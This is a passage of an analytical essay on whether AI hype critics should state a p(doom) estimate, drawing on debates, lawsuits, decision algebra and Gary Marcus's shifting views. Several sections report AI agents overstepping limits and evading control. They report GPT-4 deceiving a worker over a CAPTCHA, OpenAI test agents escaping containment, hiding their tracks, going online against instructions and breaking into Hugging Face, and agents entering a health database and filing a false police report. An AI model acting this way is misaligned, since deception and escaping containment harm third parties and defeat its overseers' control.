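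Asking for someone's p(doom) does not assume that AI could kill everyone, because they can answer "zero". Someone who puts the chance of meeting a ghost at zero hasn't admitted that there are ghosts. So a critic who answers "near zero" avoids the most damaging concession, but still accepts everything on the list.

Answering "near zero" creates a separate difficulty. There are a little over 8 billion people, so a 0.1 percent chance that all of them die is equivalent, on average, to more than 8 million deaths. Even a one-in-a-million chance is equivalent to about 8,000. An x-risk advocate can then argue that the critic's own figure justifies a large effort at prevention. The critic can reply that nobody should multiply a guess by 8 billion, but that is an objection to using the number at all, and it would have been easier to make before giving one. Answering exactly zero would avoid this argument,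 but a critic like Marcus, who thinks that superintelligence will probably exist one day, can hardly claim to be that certain.

A critic can reject the assumptions and still join the discussion, for instance by saying "I don't have a number, because nobody has a sound basis for one." Shendruk, Narayanan and Kapoor all say something like this. The argument from presupposition is therefore a good reason not to give a bare percentage, but a weaker reason to refuse to discuss the subject, since a critic who explains what is wrong with the question is already discussing it.

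### Who does the killing?

Bender's complaint about sentences that hide the people behind a computer system also applies to talk of extinction. "A company might release a product that kills us" could describe the same event as "AI might kill us", but the first also makes clear whom to regulate or sue.

AI companies can benefit when a story about a model leaves out the people involved. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card, a document describing a model's training and failures. In the card's best-known story, the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), OpenAI's version left out the testers' prompts and interventions. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that OpenAI may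 have made its product sound scarier than it was because the resulting awe is excellent publicity.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when Hugging Face reported that somebody had broken into its internal datasets. OpenAI then admitted that its own models had done it during a test of their hacking ability. In *The extinction pitch* (2026), a republished version of the Jacobin article, Seymour denies that the models "went rogue". OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse harmful requests, connected them to software for attacking computers, and set them tasks. The models inferred that a server at Hugging Face held the solutions and broke into it. Seymour concludes that the models did as they were told and that OpenAI was sloppy.

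Leigh Phillips tells the story differently in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a reply that Jacobin published a day after Seymour's article. In this account, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped from the test environment, worked together although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and tried to cover their tracks. They also went online after people had explicitly told them not to.

If Phillips is right about that instruction, Seymour's version leaves out the important fact that the agents pursued their task in a way their operators had forbidden. But OpenAI is responsible on either account, because it chose to run the test, weakened the models' refusals and failed to contain them.

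This supports the objection about agency, but simply naming the company can mislead too. "AI hacked Hugging Face" leaves out OpenAI, while "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" wrongly suggests that somebody at the company wanted it to happen. A fuller sentence would be "OpenAI lost control of models it was testing, and they broke into Hugging Face." Critics who care about responsibility can write sentences like that about extinction too.

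The computer scientist Cal Newport, himself a hype critic, talks openly about extinction but keeps the focus on what Anthropic is doing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he takes Hubinger at his word, along with another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, who wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. Newport concludes that representatives of an American company have said they are building what they believe is a weapon of mass destruction, and that they probably can't avoid deploying it by accident.

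### Where the vocabulary comes from

Gebru and Torres object to the vocabulary because of its history. While trying to write about the beliefs that drive AI development, they found it hard to keep track of which executive held which, so they coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres once belonged to these movements.

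Followers of these movements tend to hope that technology will improve or replace the human species and spread its successors through space. Gebru describes transhumanists as direct descendants of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, because they too want to create a superior kind of human. Longtermists add that if trillions of people could live in the future, some of them as digital minds, preventing those lives would be a far greater loss than any harm to people alive today. Gebru and Torres trace both the wish to build artificial general intelligence and the fear of it to this way of thinking. In the podcast episode *AGI* (2025), Bender and Hanna explained the outlook behind a forecast of superhuman AI by calling the forecasters "TESCREALists".

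The history is largely right. The term "p(doom)" did start on a rationalist forum, and both Bostrom and the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, were on the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient, were committed eugenicists, and nobody rejects a correlation for that reason. And many people who now fear AI came to the subject by another route. Hinton and Bengio, for example, began to warn the public only in 2023, late in their research careers.

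The vocabulary's origin matters more for what the words mean. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers lost potential as well as deaths, so listeners may assume that anyone who uses the term thinks never settling space would be a loss comparable to mass death. A critic who rejects that view and means only that everyone could die can say "extinction".

The argument about origins also conflicts with a popular version of the argument about marketing. Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* presents extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. If Gebru and Torres are right, the story is older than the companies. Tyler's comment about p(doom) predates OpenAI by six years. A critic who accepts both arguments should say that the industry inherited the story and found it useful, not that it made the story up.

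### Refusal in practice

On their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Bender and Hanna read out documents about AI and make fun of them, a method they call "ridicule as praxis". In Cosmic Log's *How to hold the line against AI hype* (2025), Bender said that mockery helps people get used to the idea that they needn't accept ridiculous claims. She and Hanna also recommend "strategic refusal", which means saying "absolutely not" when a technology company wants your data or wants you to use its output. Some unions have put a version of this into their contracts, which require employers to tell workers about synthetic media and let workers decline to use it.

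The podcast's episode on *AI 2027* is an example. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman within about two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had left OpenAI over safety. In the episode, Bender and Hanna said that rationalists' numbers were made up and called the scenario bad fan fiction. Hanna saw no point in debating people whose every assumption she considered absurd, and Bender agreed: "we're gonna ridicule them, is what we're gonna do." A year later, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), they mocked a panel on the existential threat of AI hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders.

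If a debate about p(doom) forces people to accept assumptions they reject, laughing at it is a quick way to reject them all, but a joke is hard to check later. *AI 2027* made specific predictions and invited critics to state their disagreements, so that people could look back and see who was right. Hanna did make one checkable point when she doubted the forecast of gigantic data centres and asked whether Microsoft and others weren't already scaling back construction. Spending on data centres has continued, and by October 2026 it was helping to prop up the US economy, according to Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*.

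### Does the talk bring in money?

People who say that doom talk is good for business may mean several things. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, distinguishes three in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Companies might hope to impress customers and investors, to distract the public from present harms, or to persuade governments that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI. He considers all three claims clearly false. The second is mainly about attention, while the other two are about money and market power.

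Seymour points out that apocalyptic claims haven't hurt the companies' valuations, and puts Anthropic's at $965 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI warn about AI while raising capital at historic levels. The warnings have not frightened investors away, but they may not have attracted any either, because a company with a fast-growing product might have raised as much, or more, without them. LeCun, who dismisses the danger, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so investors will evidently fund AI without the frightening story.

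Advertising is better evidence, because it shows what companies say when they pay to persuade people. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. Companies offered to organise viewers' book clubs and write their children's fan letters. He still argues that extinction warnings are part of the sales pitch, because a technology powerful enough to destroy civilisation could presumably also handle everyday tasks like email. But his findings suggest that companies prefer to sell convenience when they address ordinary customers directly.

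There is at least one exception, a Super Bowl commercial described by Religion News Service in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines Amazon's assistant Alexa+ killing him in several ways. Johnson infers from this that Amazon expects violent fantasies to make people buy the product. But Amazon could just as well have been trying to make light of a fear that was putting customers off. Polling suggests that customers have plenty of doubts about AI, and Serazio himself calls it "deeply unpopular".

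The best evidence that fear has raised money comes from the industry's early years. Musk, one of OpenAI's first funders, warned that AI could make humanity extinct, and OpenAI's founders justified the company in 2015 partly as a safer rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. The essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that people who feared superintelligence inspired OpenAI and other laboratories by spreading the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful. Marcus also thinks doom talk enriched the laboratories. But this money came from people who believed the warning and wanted to act on it, not from customers impressed by a dangerous product.

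An episode from 2017 is evidence against the idea that fear helps to sell AI. Amodei, then at OpenAI, had hired a policy adviser named Page Hedley, who proposed that AI companies form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley later told the New Yorker, in a passage Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, couldn't see how this would help the company and kept returning to how to raise more money. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns a plan for cooperation rather than a public warning. But if fear were the best way to sell AI, an executive so interested in fundraising would probably have noticed.

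Much of the public argument has been about whether the people warning about AI believe what they say, and there is strong evidence that many do. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a 2013 discussion in which Amodei, who did not then work in technology, debated how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, over half of 1,580 researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Alexander says most of them were academics with no company affiliation.

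The AI researcher David Krueger gave Canadian MPs a similar account, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said the idea that the concerns are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", since they go back decades, but acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Even Seymour, who had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" on X, writes in his article that he does not doubt the good faith of people like Coxon and Hubinger.

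Sincerity is a good answer to the charge that company staff are running a con, but not to Vinsel's criticism, because criti-hype doesn't require bad faith. A sincere warning can still make investors think that a company is about to own the most powerful machine in history. Serazio likewise says that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

To test that claim, researchers could offer business customers the same product with and without a warning from its maker, and see which group would pay more. They could compare how much similar companies raise after alarming and reassuring announcements, or check whether investors mention the danger when explaining why they invested. For lobbying, they could check whether the rules that companies support would cost smaller competitors more than the companies themselves. If warnings put customers off, or led to laws that cost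 the big laboratories more than they gained, that would count against the sales argument.

On the evidence here, critics can fairly say that fear of AI helped fund the industry early on, but there is less support for saying that every new mention of extinction helps sell AI. Almost all of the evidence is about warnings from inside the companies. A critic who puts the risk at one in a thousand and adds that the product still invents its sources is also giving a p(doom), but that statement would be a poor advertisement for the product.

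### Which reasons need AI to be weak?

Bender, Hanna and Seymour often support refusal with claims about what AI can't do. Those claims have become harder to defend since an AI system reached gold-medal standard in mathematics in July 2025 and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face a year later. After OpenAI admitted this, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also escaped test environments and reached outside networks. As of late 2026, AI agents can carry out long technical tasks with little human help, including some their makers did not want done.

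Seymour replies that a language model can't "hack" anything, because it only continues a sequence of text, and that OpenAI had to combine it with other software. This is accurate about the model alone, but companies sell and use the combination, which by his own account worked out how to get into the server. He also objects that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, so talk of an AI wanting to survive mistakes a pattern in its behaviour for a cause. That may be right as philosophy, but it offers little reassurance, since a chess program doesn't want anything either and still beats almost everyone who plays it.

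The hostile review *"The AI Con" Con* argues that Bender and Hanna's picture of AI would have been accurate in 2020 and hasn't advanced since. That is a reasonable criticism of their account of what the systems can do, but it doesn't address their arguments about who controls the systems or who bears the damage. The table therefore separates these two kinds of reasons for refusal.

| Reason to refuse | Does it need AI to be weak? | Effect of recent progress |
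|---|---|---|
| Language models only continue text, so they can't do much harm | Yes | Wrong for models that can use other software |
| Superintelligence is a fantasy | Yes | Harder to defend, though nobody has built one |
| Extinction warnings are criti-hype | Partly, because the warning has to go beyond the evidence | Fails for warnings about hacking, may still hold for dated predictions of extinction |
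| The question assumes too much | Mostly no | Little, except that "AI" is harder to dismiss as an empty label |
| "AI might kill us" leaves out the people responsible | No | Stronger, since more capable systems can do more damage |
| The vocabulary carries longtermist values | No | None |
| Nobody has a sound basis for a number | No | None so far |

Newport's position shows that someone can accept one of the two kinds of reason and reject the other. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale, But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he dismisses superintelligence but worries about what companies will do while trying to build it. He also points out that many of the most impressive AI systems, such as those used to study proteins or drive cars, have little to do with language models, so slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would not stop progress in AI generally. If he were wrong about superintelligence,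 his case for restraining those companies would be stronger.

Jacobin's other contributor, Phillips, understands why people on the left suspect a trick. Many of them remember the promises made for cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and the panics over the millennium bug and self-copying nanomachines. But Phillips points out that there is a wolf in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, and the false alarms are dangerous because they lead people to stop checking.

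### Is refusal a form of denial?

Some of AI's supporters say that critics have already stopped checking. In his essay *The rise of AI denialism*, Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, described scepticism about the technology as wishful thinking that would leave society unprepared for the risks. The business professor Ethan Mollick made a milder complaint on a podcast, saying that critics who call AI a scam that will go away are absent from the conversation about how to limit its harm.

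Bender answered both of them in January 2026, rejecting the suggestion that opponents of AI are frightened or badly informed. She says she and Hanna wrote a book to take part in the conversation on different terms and to draw attention to the harm people suffer when companies make and use these systems. She points to activists who oppose data centres, unions that fight the devaluing of their members' work, and teachers who help students see through marketing. These people can act without accepting that AI is inevitable, and calling them deniers makes it easier to ignore what they are asking for.

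This is a convincing answer to Mollick's complaint that critics are absent, but it is less convincing on the facts about AI. Mollick had also asked critics to test the systems on the hardest cases they could find, and Bender replied "No, thank you." She does not think it is her job to help companies show how useful their products are. Critics can object to a data centre or a labour contract without running such tests. But tests could disprove Bender's claims about what language models can and can't do, and a critic who declines to run them has to rely on other people's results.

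## What can critics gain by answering in the same terms?

Gary Marcus shares many of Bender's doubts about language models, but he answers questions about extinction. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, he explained why he thought other sceptics should take the subject seriously too. He wasn't very worried, because he couldn't think of a realistic way for machines to kill every human. But he didn't trust his imagination as a guide, because some people had once been unable to imagine heavier-than-air flight or nuclear weapons.

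It bothered Marcus that so many people in AI scoffed at the whole discussion. One computer scientist had just told him that climate change was real and AI risk was not. The two common reasons Marcus had heard were that the scenarios sound like science fiction and that nobody knows how to estimate p(doom). He answered the first by saying that science fiction sometimes comes true. No artificial satellites were in orbit when Arthur C. Clarke first wrote about them, and now there are thousands.

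His reply to the second reason is the core of the case for joining the discussion. He thinks that reason confuses what people can know with how likely something is: "Just because we can't estimate something well doesn't mean it can't kill us." Any honest estimate of the chance that synthetic biology, the engineering of new organisms, will cause a catastrophe would cover a wide range, but that is no reason to skip the precautions.

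Marcus also compared ridiculing people who fear AI to ridiculing climate warnings in the 1970s, which turned out to be a mistake. The comparison shows that mockery doesn't refute a warning, but it can't show that the warnings about AI are right. Climate scientists in the 1970s had measured rising carbon dioxide and could explain physically why it would warm the planet, but there is no comparable theory of how AI would cause extinction. Other warnings from the same period were wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and the people who doubted him were largely right.

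Marcus's argument works against anyone who concludes that a risk nobody can estimate is nothing to worry about, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor, who never claimed that the risk was zero, only that the available estimates are too unreliable to justify laws. If governments should take precautions even without a good estimate, a critic can support those precautions without stating one. The essay is therefore a strong case for talking about extinction but a weaker one for giving a percentage.

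### When a number changes a decision

The best argument for the percentage itself comes from Aryeh Englander, who wrote in an email Marcus quoted in the essay that people only really care about p(doom) "as it relates to specific decisions". Someone with a very low p(doom) might not want to restrict AI because of it, while someone with a higher one would accept larger sacrifices to avoid disaster.

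A little algebra makes this exact. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A policy costs *C*, in the same units as the loss, and removes a share *r* of the risk. It therefore lowers the probability by *rp* and the expected loss by *rpL*. The policy pays for itself when *rpL* is greater than *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

In an invented example, compulsory safety audits cost 1 unit and remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would cost 1,000. The audits are worth their cost if the probability of disaster is above 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1 percent. A halt to AI development that costs 100 units and removes half the risk is worth its cost only if that probability is above 100 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 20 percent.

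| p(doom) | Expected saving from audits (cost 1) | Worth it? | Expected saving from a halt (cost 100) | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | No | 0.5 | No |
| 5% | 5 | Yes | 25 | No |
| 50% | 50 | Yes | 250 | Yes |

The people at 5 and 50 percent agree about the audits, so they would waste their time arguing over whose number was better. They do disagree about the halt. The person at 0.1 percent rejects both policies.

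In a longer comment under the essay, Englander turned this idea into a procedure. Analysts should first find the thresholds at which a decision would change, then roughly estimate the plausible range for p(doom). If the whole range lies on one side of every threshold, they can stop, because a better estimate wouldn't change the decision. Otherwise they can split the problem into smaller questions, ask machine learning researchers the technical ones and economists the economic ones, and continue only while the answers might still affect the decision.

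This partly answers the complaint that p(doom) figures are unreliable, since an unreliable figure can be good enough for a particular choice. But it isn't enough to justify the audits in the example. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert's estimate was above the 1 percent threshold and the median superforecaster's was below it, so whether the audits are worthwhile depends on whose estimate is right.

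The threshold also depends on *r*, which is just as hard to know. If audits remove only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises from 1 to 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to increase existential risk. In their view, *r* is negative for those policies, so no value of *p* can justify them as protection against extinction. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore support opposite laws because they disagree about *r*.

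Policies usually have other benefits. Englander noted in passing that someone with a low p(doom) "might want to regulate AI for other reasons". If the audits also prevent ordinary fraud and hacking, and that benefit is worth *B*, they are worthwhile when *p* is greater than (*C* − *B*) / (*rL*). With *B* at 0.9, the threshold in the example drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Once *B* exceeds the audits' cost of 1, they are a good idea even for someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero.

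Liron Shapira discussed this kind of policy on *Doom Debates* with a guest named Liam, who had published a p(doom) of 3.38 percent and raised it to 8 percent during the episode. According to Shapira's episode notes, they looked for policies that would be an improvement at every level of p(doom). The notes also call the move from 3 to 8 percent "actually huge", and it is in terms of odds, which nearly tripled. Yet it would not change either decision in the example, since both figures are between 1 and 20 percent.

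### If the loss has no limit

The calculation breaks down if *L* is allowed to grow without limit. Some x-risk advocates count everyone who might ever live, as well as the people alive now. Suppose this makes the loss a thousand times larger, so that *L* is 1,000,000. The threshold for the audits falls to one in 100,000, and for the halt to one in 5,000. The person at 0.1 percent, who rejected both policies before, now has to accept both.

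If the loss is infinite, the threshold is zero. Any policy that removes any share of the risk is worth any finite cost, provided that *p* is above zero. Asking for someone's p(doom) becomes pointless, because 0.1 percent and 50 percent lead to the same choice. The calculation also can't rank policies. A halt might prevent a disaster, but it might also cause one by handing the lead to a more careless developer, and subtracting one infinite expected loss from another has no defined result. Philosophers have long made similar objections to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

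Critics can keep the number meaningful in several ways. They can count only people alive today, decline to act on extremely small probabilities, or apply the long view to the costs as well. If halting AI would deprive all future generations of cures for disease, then *C* grows along with *L*, and if both become a thousand times larger, the threshold stays the same. Each of these choices is controversial, and each can matter more than whether *p* is 1 percent or 10. A critic who states only a *p* leaves somebody else to choose the other numbers, and an x-risk advocate may choose an *L* large enough to make almost any *p* sound like an emergency.

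### A low number as a way to disagree

A number can also show how far apart two people are. After debating the economist Robin Hanson on his programme, Shapira put his own p(doom) at about 50 percent and called Hanson's, which was under 1 percent, "shockingly different". A listener who heard only that Hanson was sceptical and Shapira was worried might have thought they disagreed mainly in tone. Shapira thought the two-hour debate had uncovered some of the reasons for the gap, but far from all of them.

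"Under 1 percent" is an imprecise answer because it covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion. It is precise enough to reject the audits in the first example, where the threshold is 1 percent. If the threshold were 0.1 percent, nobody could tell whether Hanson's estimate was above or below it.

Yann LeCun, a critic with a low p(doom), reportedly answered with a comparison, "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. LeCun's answer is useful because it directly challenges that ranking. It doesn't translate into a percentage, since people also disagree about the probability of nuclear war.

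LeCun has also given reasons, which are easier to argue with than a number. He pointed out that the smartest individual doesn't always end up in charge, and concluded that humans would always set the agenda for machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker endorsed the argument. In the 2023 essay, Marcus agreed about smart individuals but called the conclusion circular. Developers want to build an AI that behaves like a brilliant employee with no wish to take over, but the dispute is about whether they can, and LeCun had assumed they would. Marcus made this objection without knowing or needing LeCun's p(doom), and it would apply equally to someone who used the same argument to defend 5 percent.

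### Does a number get a critic heard?

Supporters of answering also say that it keeps critics in the conversation with officials and journalists. Lina Khan's p(doom) estimate of 15 percent, given while she ran the Federal Trade Commission, is some evidence that officials take part in that conversation. But she was one of the people critics were trying to reach, and her answer doesn't show that a critic's number influenced her or that she would have ignored a critic who refused to give one.

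Khan's answer doesn't show that her p(doom) guided her work either. In September 2024 her agency announced a group of cases against companies over deceptive claims about AI, including one that had advertised a "robot lawyer". The cases rested on consumer protection law and would have been just as strong if she had put her p(doom) at zero. But they suggest that someone can state a fairly high p(doom) and still take action against AI hype.

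Journalists do consult sceptics about extinction. In *AI risks*, a CBS report from September, Pogue (2026) interviewed Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo about the dangers, then asked Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI programme, whether to take seriously the recent declarations that AI threatens humanity. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, on the editor's blog at Talking Points Memo, sent readers to one of Marcus's posts and called him "highly respected".

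Pinker received an even more detailed hearing. Scott Alexander, irritated by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined because he thought live debates too confrontational, but replied with an open letter listing reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the topic "dishonorable" and then responded to it. In November, Pinker (2026) published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long article on intelligence, rationality and the difference between AI safety and AI doom. By then, podcasters and debating societies had sent Alexander many offers to host the two of them.

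These are well-known people whom the press would probably have consulted anyway. Marcus had already testified to the Senate, next to Sam Altman, when he wrote his essay on p(doom). Bender refuses to join the discussion on these terms, yet TIME has profiled her and public radio has interviewed her. Some of the experts at Schumer's forum declined to give a number, but they had already been invited. Refusing may be harder for a little-known critic, but none of these examples tests that.

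Giving a p(doom) estimate can matter more on a programme about such estimates. Marcus's and Shapira's estimates framed their debate, but the segment on p(doom) filled only about a seventh of it. According to the published chapter list for *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, the other subjects included Marcus's scepticism, how soon advanced AI might arrive, whether superintelligence is real, whether AI could keep improving itself, and how a catastrophe might happen. Giving a number was a way for Marcus to reach an audience worried about extinction and discuss those other subjects with them.

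### Holding companies to their own warnings

A critic who takes extinction talk seriously can also use it against the companies. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new AI models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the groups were suing under California's unfair competition law. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems, and that the threat has forced the groups to divert resources from other work.

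Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accepts near its start what the companies say about the danger: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It then quotes the companies at length, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Amodei's 25 percent and Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction". It also cites a filing to investors in which Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

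Talk of extinction may help companies look powerful, but it also gives their opponents evidence that the companies knew about the danger. A company can hardly tell a judge that nobody could have foreseen a disaster its own chief executive has been publicly predicting. The groups can add that no other industry is allowed to treat unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all".

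However, the quotations are weaker evidence than they seem when read together. The groups say that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of everyone on Earth. Among the statements they quote first, only Amodei's contains a probability, and that probability was not of extinction. They add that the threat Amodei described includes a large-scale biological attack, but their source is a 2023 news report, published two years before he gave the 25 percent figure. The insurance warning is also weak evidence, because companies list anything that might go wrong in the risk sections of such filings, partly to protect themselves if investors sue.

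To sign this complaint, a hype critic would also have to join the groups in endorsing the companies' claim that AI will soon begin to improve itself and become "superhumanly powerful", which many hype critics dispute. If the claim is wrong, the groups have lent it the credibility of a consumer group, as Vinsel's idea of criti-hype would predict. But the groups also rely on, and begin with, things that AI agents have already done, such as gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

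California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used OpenAI's warnings as evidence against it without endorsing the most dramatic ones. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and says the attack was entirely foreseeable. He cites as evidence that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew its models could behave destructively. OpenAI has also admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

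Bonta uses some of this vocabulary when he quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and he calls the need for controls urgent. But a judge who found the idea of extinction absurd could still rule in his favour, because the attack has already happened and the question is whether OpenAI took proper care. The nonprofits have a harder task because they want to stop all new models at five companies, and such a costly measure is difficult to justify unless the danger is just as large. It is too early to know whether a court will accept either argument.

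### Marcus from 2023 to 2026

Marcus has answered questions about extinction for longer than most hype critics, so his record is the best available test of what happens to a critic who does. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but two months later he did not sign the one-sentence statement on extinction. He told the news agency AFP that the existential threat might be "overblown", and described how people might use AI to manipulate markets and start a crisis that escalated into nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he added, according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. His main short-term worry was that disinformation would decide elections.

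The distinction was clear to Marcus, but a signature doesn't always show what someone thinks. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, unlike Marcus, signed the extinction statement, then told Shapira that humanity was not doomed but "screwed". Neither man expects extinction, but anyone judging by signatures alone would think Vardi does.

In the May 2025 debate, Marcus told Shapira that extinction was very unlikely because humans are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. By July he had raised his estimate to "maybe 3%", much higher than a month earlier, and in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* he explained that the reason was Elon Musk. When Musk's company launched Grok 4 that month, Musk said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Grok was producing antisemitic and sexually violent text, and Marcus inferred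 that the company was trying to control it mainly by trial and error. Musk also wanted military contracts and billions of robots.

In this scenario, Marcus was imagining an extremely powerful and reckless person in charge of AI that was "not necessarily very smart". A reader who saw only that a famous sceptic's p(doom) had gone up would probably have guessed instead that he had become more impressed by AI. Marcus also thought that Musk had almost no chance of deploying a billion robots within the decade, and he didn't explain how he got from there to 3 percent.

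Marcus's recommendations changed much less than his estimate. In the invented example, moving from under 1 percent to 3 percent would have turned an opponent of safety audits into a supporter. But Marcus was already asking for precautions in 2023, when he thought extinction was even less likely, because he also worried about unreliable systems and criminals with access to AI. In 2025 he wanted regulation, audits, legal liability and international treaties. He already considered such policies justified by their benefits other than reducing extinction risk.

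Marcus changed more in how he wrote about the people who warn of extinction. In 2023 he had defended them from ridicule. In his 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he accused them of speeding up the technology they wanted to slow down. He wrote that by insisting superhuman AI was close, they gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. When Amodei resisted letting the US military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in control, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI, which was more willing. Marcus suggested that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

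Marcus is right to be cautious there, because he has no direct evidence of what influenced Hegseth. A defence secretary might want capable software without a supplier's restrictions even if nobody had warned him about extinction. Company executives were also promising superhuman AI, and it is hard to separate the effect of their promises from that of the warnings.

He repeated the charge in September 2026, after the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper interviewed Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic. Marcus defended Coxon against false claims about his career and valued his account of what people inside the companies believe. But he told viewers not to worry about extinction by 2030, and complained that investors put in billions more each time someone "screams" that AI will kill everyone. He said "Doomers" are very good at getting publicity, and his examples include "the Pause letter",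 which he had signed himself.

He also complained that he had never seen any of them explain convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill every person. In 2023 he had warned against relying too much on that kind of objection, since his inability to think of a convincing scenario didn't mean there wasn't one. The two positions are compatible, because it is reasonable to ask for more detail from people who predict extinction within a few years than from people who merely refuse to rule it out. But he now relies on the lack of a convincing scenario much more than he used to.

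Some of his technical reasons for calm are also out of date. In the 2026 essay he reprinted a passage from the previous summer in which he was "hard-pressed" to find any field where language models truly acted without human intervention. A few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. His main reason for a low p(doom) doesn't depend on that passage. He has argued since 2023 that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, even for someone who was trying. He has also kept asking for more safety work, and wrote in the 2026 essay that even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare.

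## Can critics change what the words mean?

Marcus's alternative to p(doom), p(catastrophe), is still a probability, but of a different event. Other critics have kept the word "existential" but widened its meaning. Some have stopped using probabilities and looked for policies that make sense however large the risk turns out to be.

### A different number

Marcus's p(catastrophe) is the probability of an incident that kills at least one percent of the population, or a little over 80 million people today. It can't be lower than the probability of extinction, because an event that kills everybody also kills one percent. Marcus gave no figure for it. The term would appeal to a hype critic mainly because such a disaster doesn't require superintelligence. Marcus's scenario of market manipulation that ends in war, for example, needs only criminals who use AI to shut down the American power grid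 and internet, and a government that wrongly blames Russia.

Marcus also suggested a conditional version. Researchers often argue about p(doom | superintelligence), the probability of doom given that superintelligence exists. Marcus told readers to worry about p(catastrophe | widespread AI adoption), whatever they thought of p(doom). Critics who consider superintelligence a fantasy have to imagine that it exists to estimate the first probability. They can accept widespread adoption as a premise much more easily, since companies were already putting AI into a wide range of products when Marcus wrote.

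Taken literally, though, the conditional version includes disasters that have nothing to do with AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 9 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. So a person who thinks AI will never hurt anyone could honestly answer "9 percent", with wars and pandemics in mind. To find out how much AI adds, you would have to subtract the risk in a world without it:

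p(catastrophe | adoption) − p(catastrophe | no adoption)

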